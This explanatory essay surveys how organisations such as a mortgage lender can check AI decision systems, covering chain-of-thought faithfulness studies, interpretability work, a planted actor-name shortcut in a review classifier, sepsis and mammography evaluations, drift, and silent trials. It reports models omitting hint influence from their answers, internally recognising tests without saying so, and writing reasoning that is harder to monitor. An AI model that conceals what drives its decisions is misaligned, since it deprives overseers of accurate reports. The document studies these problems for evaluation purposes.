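A lender can improve on this by asking the system why it made a particular decision, removing related factors both one at a time and together, and counting how many decisions change. The study's main lesson should still hold after these improvements, because an answer about what generally matters can sound exactly like an answer about what the system did. Researchers who looked inside one model found that it described the schoolbook method of addition when it had used a different method.

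### Reasoning written before the decision

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer. A common test of that working adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its working mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study of this kind, found that models that used the hint did not always mention it.

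*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) distinguishes a model's working from the final answer that a user sees. It covers 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its working but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. An organisation that kept only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about an eighth if it had also kept the working.

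Models may disclose a learned shortcut less than an eighth of the time. They can easily quote a hint because it is a sentence in the prompt, but a learned tendency to treat thirty-year-olds as parents on leave is not written down anywhere.

Organisations can also alter a system's written reasoning to test whether it affects the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the text short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. Suppose the lender's system writes "the employer has closed, so the income may not return" and then proposes a loan modification. The lender can change that line to "she returns to work in September" and let the system continue. If it still proposes a modification, that line probably didn't determine the decision. Thorough testing means generating the text many times, which *Reasoning Theater*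 (2026) notes can take too much computing power for very large models or very long reasoning.

The results of such experiments vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study reviewed in *Lie to Me* found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models not trained to reason, though it used only one kind of hint. According to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), larger models follow their written steps more closely, whatever further training they have had. If that holds for the lender's system, a mistake in its written steps is a reason to doubt its decision.

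However, a model can follow its written steps and still leave something out. Its reasoning might correctly lead from the employer's closure to the modification without mentioning that the borrower's postcode tipped a close decision. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a problem from the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one does not establish the other. Written reasoning is probably most dependable when the system couldn't reach its answer without it, as when it adds up a year of irregular wages. It deserves less trust when the system could make the judgement directly from the record.

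Having a model check the reasoning is only a partial solution. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models their own earlier reasoning in a separate session and asked them to find illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so staff would have had to review most of the answers anyway.

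### When the explanation is true but the decision is wrong

Even a faithful explanation can be wrong about the world. A system might defer a borrower's payments because it predicts that their income will return, give that as its reason, and be wrong about the income. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether good decisions and true explanations go together. The main model, Claude Opus 4.5, repeatedly chose a change to a technical system, explained how it would help, and received measurements of the result.

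In one set of tasks, the model tried to make programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler turned them into machine instructions. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurements supported its explanations only 41% of the time. For one change, the model's explanation was that it would reduce failed memory look-ups. The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of failed look-ups stayed at 22.2%.

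The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the training of a small neural network, where the measurements were more direct. These measurements supported 90% of the model's explanations, but only 60% of its changes helped. In one case, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but the network's error rose by 52% after the change it chose.

These percentages are uncertain. An appendix gives success rates of only 20 to 33% for tasks of the first kind and doesn't explain the difference from the 72%. The two sets of tasks also differ in many ways other than how directly the model could observe results, so the study can't establish why the pattern reversed. And an explanation counted as correct if the measurement changed as predicted, which could happen by coincidence.

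The individual cases alone show that a lender should grade the system's diagnosis of a borrower's problem separately from its choice of relief. A system may recognise that a borrower's job has gone for good and still choose relief that adds to the debt. It may also choose the right relief for a false reason that will lead it to the wrong choice for the next borrower.

### What a stated reason is good for

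An organisation can test a stated reason, because it implies which changes to a case should alter the decision. If the system gives the employer's closure as its reason for refusing a deferral, the decision should change when the letter reports parental leave instead, and stay the same when only the borrower's age changes. The lender can run both versions within minutes. An explanation such as "you would have qualified with £1,000 less debt" is even easier to check, because the lender only has to enter the lower debt. Stated reasons also suggest paired-case tests of factors that the testers may not have thought of. If the system keeps failing the tests that its reasons suggest, the lender should stop showing those reasons to staff as explanations.

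Reasons also help the person affected, who in some places has a legal right to an explanation. A borrower who is told she was refused because of a permanent loss of income can reply that she has a new job starting in May, which may not have been in the record. If she is told only that she was refused, she has nothing to answer. Under Robodebt, a recipient who knew that the department had assumed earnings of A$1,000 every fortnight could have replied that the job ended in December.

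This works only if disproving the reason has consequences. If the stated reason is not what produced the system's decision, correcting it may leave the decision unchanged. A borrower who proves that she has a new job could then receive a second refusal with a different reason. The lender can prevent this by having a person decide the case afresh whenever a borrower shows that the stated reason is false.

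## Evidence from inside the model

A system's decisions and stated reasons do not establish how it reached a decision, so some researchers study the computation itself. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside language models and other networks represent, because these networks are too large for anyone to read.

### Features, connections and circuits

A language model processes text in layers. Its working state is a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Queloz and Beckmann describe three kinds of structure that researchers look for.

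A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that represents something. Researchers found a feature that was active whenever the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language. When they strengthened it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge, so the feature affected the output and was not just correlated with the topic. A connection is a learned link through which one feature activates or suppresses another, such as the link from the Michael Jordan feature to the basketball feature.

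A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a procedure. For example, one small network learned to add numbers that wrap around to zero after a maximum, like the hours on a clock. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles.

Features are hard to find because a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, its basic computing units. It stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, an arrangement called superposition, so a single neuron responds to many unrelated things.

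### A diagnosis traced step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, arrived at a medical suggestion. They gave the model a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They then asked it which one other symptom a doctor should check for, and it answered "visual disturbances".

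A doctor would ask this because the symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect sight. But the model might have picked the phrase only because it often appears near the same words in medical texts.

To find out, the researchers built a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by reading the texts that activated them, and drew a graph of which features activated which. Features for pregnancy, and less strongly those for blood pressure, activated a group of features for preeclampsia, a word that did not appear in the question. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the disease, including visual disturbances. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active.

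The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by suppressing the preeclampsia features in the original model. The original model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. If its first answer had come directly from the wording of the question, suppressing those features should have made little difference.

This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on the disease, but only in cases like this one. Links between preeclampsia and its symptoms do not help the model recognise heart failure. When Lindsey and colleagues described a man who had been tired and breathless for a month and had swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question is excellent for distinguishing two possible heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen it for that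 reason. They also note that the pregnancy case was a textbook one and that their tools are not advanced enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

When a model uses one procedure for several tasks, evidence from one task can support trust in the others. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours, according to research that Queloz and Beckmann describe. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, and later layers convert 14 into February. Evidence that these neurons add numbers correctly is therefore also evidence about the model's month calculations, as long as it keeps using them for months. Much of the knowledge a mortgage lender's system needs is less general, since links it has learned about parental leave may be useless for seasonal work.

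### Good results from a shortcut

The experiment with film reviews and actors' names comes from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025). The researchers planted the shortcut by putting one actor's name in some of the positive training reviews and another's in some of the negative ones. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. The model classified 77% of the test reviews correctly with their original names, but accuracy fell by 33 percentage points, to below half, when the researchers inserted the name linked to the opposite verdict. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review that had the name linked to the opposite verdict.

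A paired-case test that swapped names exposed the shortcut, and looking inside the model showed how it worked. A few attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, detected the name and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review.

To check this, the researchers gave the model positive reviews with a neutral name and inserted the signals that the "bad" actor's name had produced in those heads. Accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. The name itself lowered it to 64%, so the signals accounted for a little over half of the effect. Switching off the heads substantially reduced the shortcut's influence and did little harm to the model's other work.

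A lender could use a repair like this, but Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names to look for. A lender with no reason to suspect that its system relies on postcodes needs a method that finds suspicious words without being told what to look for. Eshuijs and colleagues propose one that traces the heads' early predictions back to the words that caused them. It worked well on planted names, but that is weaker evidence that it would find a shortcut nobody knew about.

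### Errors despite an accurate map

A model can also look worse than it is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey had a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east", and the models learned to predict the next move. The training data included no map, but nearly all the moves the models predicted were legal.

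The researchers then had the models produce routes between 6,400 pairs of places and drew the map that the routes implied. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". To check whether occasional errors could explain these results, they also added random errors to correct routes at the models' error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

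In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside one of these models, which had learned from random journeys instead of direct ones. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the model's internal state over the times when the taxi was there, then subtracted the model's overall average. They call the result the intersection's feature, *u*. By comparing the model's state with these features, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

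A position that researchers can read might still play no part in the model's choices, so they also edited it. To make the model act as though a taxi at intersection X were at intersection T, they changed its internal state *h* to

*h* + 1.5*u*<sub>T</sub> − 1.5*u*<sub>X</sub>.

Both intersections were one move from the destination, but in different directions. After the edit, the model chose the correct move from T in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when the researchers used the features of random intersections instead.

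The model made illegal moves because the features for different intersections overlap. On journeys much longer than those in training, the signal for the taxi's position could become so weak that the feature for another intersection was stronger. The model then made a move that was legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi was. These errors were not random, which may be why the random errors that Vafa and colleagues added did less damage to the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout each journey, the share of journeys with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

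Many mix-ups were harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. A lender's system could likewise confuse two kinds of borrower without error, as long as both need the same relief. The confusion would be noticed only when a new policy treated them differently.

The original verdict still looks right for two other models, trained on the shortest or nearly shortest routes. The same method could reliably read the taxi's position at only 13% of intersections for one and 17% for the other. Yet the model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time, so it would have looked excellent on ordinary journeys. When Vafa and colleagues forced it to make its lowest-ranked legal move about one time in ten, it completed only 6% of its journeys without an illegal move. The model with the accurate map almost always succeeded under the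 same conditions.

Testing the models on detours was enough on its own to show which was more robust. Analysing the better model's internals explained why it still failed on harder journeys and what would improve it.

### Adding one way and explaining another

Looking inside a model can also show whether its explanations describe the method it actually used. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The model's explanation, however, described only the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

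The likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Queloz and Beckmann interpret potemkin understanding as the same kind of split between explaining and doing.

### Four questions about a system

Queloz and Beckmann use such findings to define understanding in terms of what happens inside a model. A model understands what it is doing in a case if its output comes from sound machinery that the case has correctly activated and that controls the output. Machinery is sound to the extent that its features, connections and circuits match the things that matter to the task and how they depend on one another. The definition leads to four questions, which a lender could put as follows:

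- **Presence:** Does the system contain machinery that distinguishes a temporary loss of income from a permanent one?
- **Recruitment:** Does a borrower's letter activate that machinery, even if it says "they've shut the plant" instead of "my employer has closed"?
- **Control:** Does the system apply the machinery to the right facts, and does the result settle the relief, or does something else outweigh it, such as the tone of the letter?
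- **Scope:** For which borrowers, letters and conditions does all this hold?

The taxi model had an accurate map but sometimes applied it to the wrong place. A model's reliable mechanisms can also be outweighed by less reliable ones. Researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the content was.

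These distinctions separate the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the machinery is, from its hold, which is how reliably the model activates that machinery correctly and uses it to determine the output.

Suppose two systems each choose the wrong relief for a quarter of borrowers whose employers have closed. The first has a shallow understanding because it recognises closures only in manufacturing, so it needs to learn about closures in other industries. The second recognises every closure, but this understanding does not reliably guide its decisions because a cheerful letter sometimes outweighs it. Further training in using what it already knows may be enough. A model that has too little room to work out an answer may just need to write out more reasoning first.

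The lender could also tell these two systems apart by testing paired cases that vary the industry and the tone, if it thought to vary both. It mainly needs the error rate to decide whether to use either system today. Depth and hold matter more when it wants to repair a system or predict how it will handle new kinds of case.

### Two mistaken inferences

Queloz and Beckmann call it a "localisation fallacy" to conclude that a model doesn't understand a case because the circuit it uses for the same task in other cases is idle. A different circuit may be doing the same job. In one study, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of components that was enough for a task, discouraging each search from reusing connections, and found several sets with little overlap. If a supplier offered to warn the lender whenever the system's usual circuit for recognising closures was idle, many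 of the warnings could be false.

The "heuristic exclusion fallacy" is concluding that a model doesn't understand a task because a crude rule of thumb contributes to its answer. Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 using two crude paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit, 5. Together they give the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

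This does not excuse every crude rule that an organisation finds. The film-review model also combined the actor's name with the rest of the review, and the combination often gave the wrong verdict. A combination needs to keep giving the right answer when circumstances change. Paired-case tests can check whether it does, without anyone deciding where one circuit ends and another begins.

### How much the tools can see

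Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the replacement model reproduced the original imperfectly, and part of the computation remained unexplained. A graph that shows no shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using one. Lindsey and colleagues accept a similar limit for safety audits, where failing to find a problem should only slightly increase confidence that there isn't one.

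Suppressing a feature is more informative when the output changes than when it stays the same. When researchers suppressed a GPT-2 component that copied a name into the answer, backup components in later layers took over. So the preeclampsia features might have mattered even if suppressing them had changed nothing.

Another objection is that the most complete findings come from small models. The taxi model did a single task in a world with a fixed set of places and exact rules. Queloz and Beckmann reply that such findings show what this type of network can learn, that larger models tend to generalise at least as well, and that researchers can study how a model handles one task without reconstructing the whole model. This is a good answer to the claim that large models must rely on memorised examples. But it does not show that a particular system has learned sound mechanisms for handling mortgage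 hardship, and they acknowledge that a model able to form such mechanisms may not have formed them.

Researchers also disagree about how unified a model's understanding is likely to be. Freeborn expects it to be "fractured", made up of fragments that are each reliable within a limited area, with few general principles behind them. Queloz and Beckmann reject that term because many mechanisms can make a model more robust. On either view, a lender with evidence about borrowers on parental leave still needs separate evidence about borrowers whose employers have closed.

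### What an organisation can obtain

How much an organisation can check depends on whether it has the model's weights (its learned parameters). If the lender runs an open-weight model, it can adapt the method from the taxi study. It would collect letters in which staff have confirmed the reason for the income drop, average the model's internal state over the closure letters and over the parental-leave letters, and subtract the parental-leave average from the closure average. It would then check whether this difference distinguishes the two reasons in new letters. Some of those should avoid words like "closed", because the difference may otherwise reflect the word rather than the reason. The lender would then add the difference to the internal state while the system handles a parental-leave letter. If the proposed relief changes, and random edits of the same size do not change it, the system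 probably uses this information.

That method requires the lender to know what it is looking for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method without that requirement. One language model describes an internal state in words, another tries to rebuild the state from the description, and training rewards them for a close match. The code and trained versions for popular open models are publicly available. Training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a lender should treat each description as a hypothesis to test.

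Other tools give only a rough picture. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps where five models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. It reports that Llama3.3-70B processes most of its medical knowledge in the first half of its layers, but knowing this would not help a hospital decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

An organisation without access to a model's weights has only its own behavioural tests and whatever the developer publishes. Developers publish some internal evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but it mostly concerns misconduct. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of the model's internal states during training and the internal features behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, lists features such as "strategic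 manipulation" and "security bypass".

Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 included interpretability analyses in its assessment of reckless and destructive actions. The opening summary of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests and malicious instructions to agents. A lender can learn from such cards how the developer looked for dangerous behaviour, but not how the model weighs a closed factory against a cheerful letter.

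Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's internal states indicated that it had recognised a test, but its output did not mention this. The lender could ask its supplier to run the same check while the system processes the lender's paired cases.

Queloz and Beckmann suggest that future system cards might certify that sound machinery governs a model's work on particular tasks. Anthropic's interpretability team has been moving away from the research that would make this possible. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, and now puts more effort into safety research that could have an effect within 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less revealing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude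 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

For now, a lender that wants internal evidence about mortgage decisions has to either run its own tests on an open-weight model or require its supplier by contract to run them on the lender's letters.

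## Results from systems in use

Few organisations can inspect a model's internals, but most can track the outcomes of its decisions. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "indifferentists" for people who think good results are all anyone needs. The best support for this view comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden.

### A screening trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and helped them look for cancers.

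In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results ruled out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists.

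The benefit to the women is harder to measure than the 80.5% suggests. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Many of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may still have helped, but some might never have caused harm, and two years is too short to tell.

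Even so, this is much better evidence than most organisations have, for four reasons. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average, even in circumstances that nobody recorded. Missed cancers usually come to light eventually, however the software rated the scan. The task is also fairly stable, since economic conditions don't change how a tumour looks. Finally, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial tested the software together with people who could catch its mistakes, and doesn't show that the software could work alone.

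A similar screening programme could adopt the software on this evidence without asking whether it understands cancer, so the indifferentists are right about this case. But such evidence is rare even in medicine. According to an analysis reported in HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices that the American regulator had authorised.

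### What a run of successes can establish

Most organisations have only a track record as evidence. Suppose a mortgage lender reviews 300 of its system's decisions and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 cases is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that.

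Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* clean cases is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule assumes that future cases will resemble the reviewed ones, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the reviewers would have noticed any failure.

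Testing a system on rare circumstances takes far more cases. Suppose that one borrower in 500 has lost income that an insurer has since made up. A system that got all of these borrowers wrong and everyone else right would be 99.8% accurate. A random sample of 300 borrowers has a 55% chance of containing none of them. To see 300 such borrowers, the lender would need about 150,000 requests (500 × 300), which would take seven and a half years at 20,000 requests a year.

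Deliberate sampling is much quicker. The lender can search its old files for letters that mention an insurance payment, or write such cases itself, and review 300 of them in a few weeks. If the system fails 30, the lender has found a 10% failure rate that adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate, far too little to notice in the monthly figures. This method works only for circumstances that somebody has thought of, though complaints and appeals can suggest more.

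### Which past cases resemble this one

A claim based on a track record also depends on which past cases the organisation counts. Suppose a borrower's income has halved because the only large employer in her town, where she worked, has closed. The system may have handled 300 borrowers with halved incomes without a mistake, which gives an upper limit of 1% on its error rate. But only 12 of those borrowers may have worked for a firm that closed, and 12 cases without a mistake give an upper limit of 22%. If none of the 12 lived in a town that depended on one employer, the organisation has no track record for cases like hers.

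The lender can't tell from the record which of these figures applies. That depends on whether the town's economy affects her chance of finding another job, which is something the system should have considered. The lender is in the same position as Queloz and Beckmann's imagined doctor, because judging which cases are alike requires the understanding that the track record was supposed to make unnecessary.

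But that understanding can come from people rather than the system. A debt adviser could tell the lender that towns with one large employer are different, and the lender could then set those cases apart. The objection is most serious when nobody knows what makes a case unusual, as with the doctor's patient. It matters little in mammography, where the trial included a broad range of women and detection improved across ages and breast densities.

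### The Epic sepsis model

Even a very large track record can mislead an organisation. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that warned hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Prompt treatment saves lives. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

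*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of them antibiotics in time. The alert could have prompted earlier treatment in just 183 stays.

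Part of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that this definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would also have missed more patients. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect what doctors already suspected.

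Hospitals used the model without noticing how badly it performed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge accuracy across all patients. A nurse who sees one false alarm can't know that seven out of eight are false, and may never connect a missed case with the lack of an alert. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests in which the first version scored from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

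Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

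The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 on a 100-point scale at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The study also excluded 10 to 30% of sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

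### Outcomes that stay hidden

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, approves 800 and sees 40 defaults. It knows that 95% of the approved borrowers repaid, but its records would look the same whether 20 or 180 of the 200 people it refused would have repaid. The repayment rate could even rise while the system refused more good applicants.

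Court records also cannot show what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from an experiment on risk scores for judges to simulate how other decisions would have turned out, but could do so only for defendants whom the judges had released.

The bank can estimate how many of the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a random few of them. If 14 of 20 such borrowers repay, the share of all these applicants who would repay is probably between 48% and 85%. That range is wide, but the bank had no estimate before. It has to accept some bad loans to get this information, and a hospital usually can't do the equivalent by withholding treatment.

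### Decisions that change what they predict

Some recorded outcomes no longer test the prediction because someone acted on it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses what happens when clinicians respond to a warning by preventing the event it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who would all have deteriorated, and treatment prevents this in 70 of them. Those 70 will appear in the hospital's data as false alarms, so the model will look less accurate as treatment improves.

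If the hospital then retrained the model on these data, the model would learn that such patients are at low risk, as the pneumonia models did with asthma patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) suggests that this problem may help explain why hospitals use so few of the many accurate models for intensive care.

A prediction can also affect the outcome used to judge it. In the test of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore make a doubtful case count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect less likely. But patients who never received treatment didn't count as sepsis cases, so missing them did not lower the model's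 score. Similarly, if a mortgage lender refuses a borrower relief because its system predicts a default, the refusal could cause the default and make the prediction appear correct.

A randomised trial largely avoids these problems because it compares the outcomes of two groups, instead of comparing predictions with outcomes that the predictions have altered. The lender could let the system choose the relief for a randomly chosen half of its borrowers and staff choose for the rest, then compare arrears and total debt two years later.

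### Drift

Good past results do not guarantee that a system will stay accurate, because its performance can change as cases or conditions move away from those it learned from. This change is called drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million people to predict who will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Among veterans with scores in the top tenth, 18.3% went into hospital or died after the 2016 scores, compared with 14.3% after the 2020 scores. The researchers estimated that this meant 18,288 more false positives. They found no significant drift before the pandemic, so two years of stable results would have given no warning of the later decline.

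The published figures suggest that the model identified veterans at risk about as well in 2020 as in 2016. In both years, the tenth of veterans it ranked highest contained about 48% of those who were later hospitalised or died. The share of all veterans with such an outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. For 2016, 48% of 3.8% is 1.8% of all veterans, or 18% of the top tenth. For 2020, 48% of 3.0% is 1.4% of all veterans, or 14% of the top tenth. Nearly all of the decline in the proportion of correct flags therefore came from the outcome becoming rarer. Staff still had more false positives to deal with, but flagging fewer veterans might have helped as much as a new model.

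Drift in the inputs can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, trained a model to predict which patients would miss MRI appointments at a Zurich hospital. One of its strongest predictors was the entry "None Given" where staff should have recorded the reason for the appointment. That entry appeared on 13 to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but on only 5 to 6% by 2023. A missing reason probably doesn't cause anyone to miss a scan, so its value as a predictor depended on how staff filled in the form.

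An organisation can monitor changes in a system's inputs from the first day, but outcomes may take months or years to appear. A mortgage lender could count how many letters mention closures, insurance or parental leave each month, and review a sample of decisions when the mix changes. There is little evidence about how often organisations do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on medical AI in use, found few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

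### Running a system silently

Before a system affects anyone, an organisation can collect results by running it on live cases while staff decide as usual. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation and defines it as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patients or the institution's operations. The system has to work with records as they arrive, including late entries and empty fields. Because nobody acts on its output, its predictions can't change the outcomes, although the staff's decisions still can.

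Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a set of language-model agents in a silent run from May to July 2025. The agents read 884 doctors' notes, looking for six side effects of a cancer treatment, and the researchers compared the results with human review. The researchers used the F<sub>1</sub> score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed events and false alarms. The agents had scored 0.92 at detecting current side effects in older notes. In the silent run, they scored 0.72 on a slightly broader measure that also covered the cause of the side effect and the doctor's certainty. They matched the human reviewers on severity in only 62% of the notes. The researchers had expected lower scores because both the patients and the way doctors wrote notes had changed.

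In the earlier test on old notes, a simple search for 779 terms detected side effects about as well as some of the language models, or better, so a system can score well on detection just by matching words. But a word search can't judge how severe a side effect is, and the agents were also much worse at judging severity than at detection.

Running a system without acting on its output, then comparing that output with existing decisions, can show whom each one misses. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test of this kind for a rental-assistance programme. In September 2022, a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, while the programme gave out aid as before. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The model had picked out 17 people who became homeless without having asked for or received aid. Twelve people on the list did receive aid,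 which may have kept some of them housed, so the model could have been right about more than 22.

That result doesn't show that giving aid to the other 17 would have kept them housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to find out, and the Zurich study shows why such trials matter. McMahon and colleagues first ran their model for 13 months without acting on its predictions. Over that time its score, on the measure used for the sepsis models, fell from 0.65 to 0.61. Staff then tried to phone a random selection of the patients it rated most likely to miss a scan. Patients missed 21.9% of the 274 appointments in this group and 22.0% of the 460 in the control group. Patients who answered the phone missed fewer appointments than those who did not, but people who answer calls may be more likely to turn up anyway.

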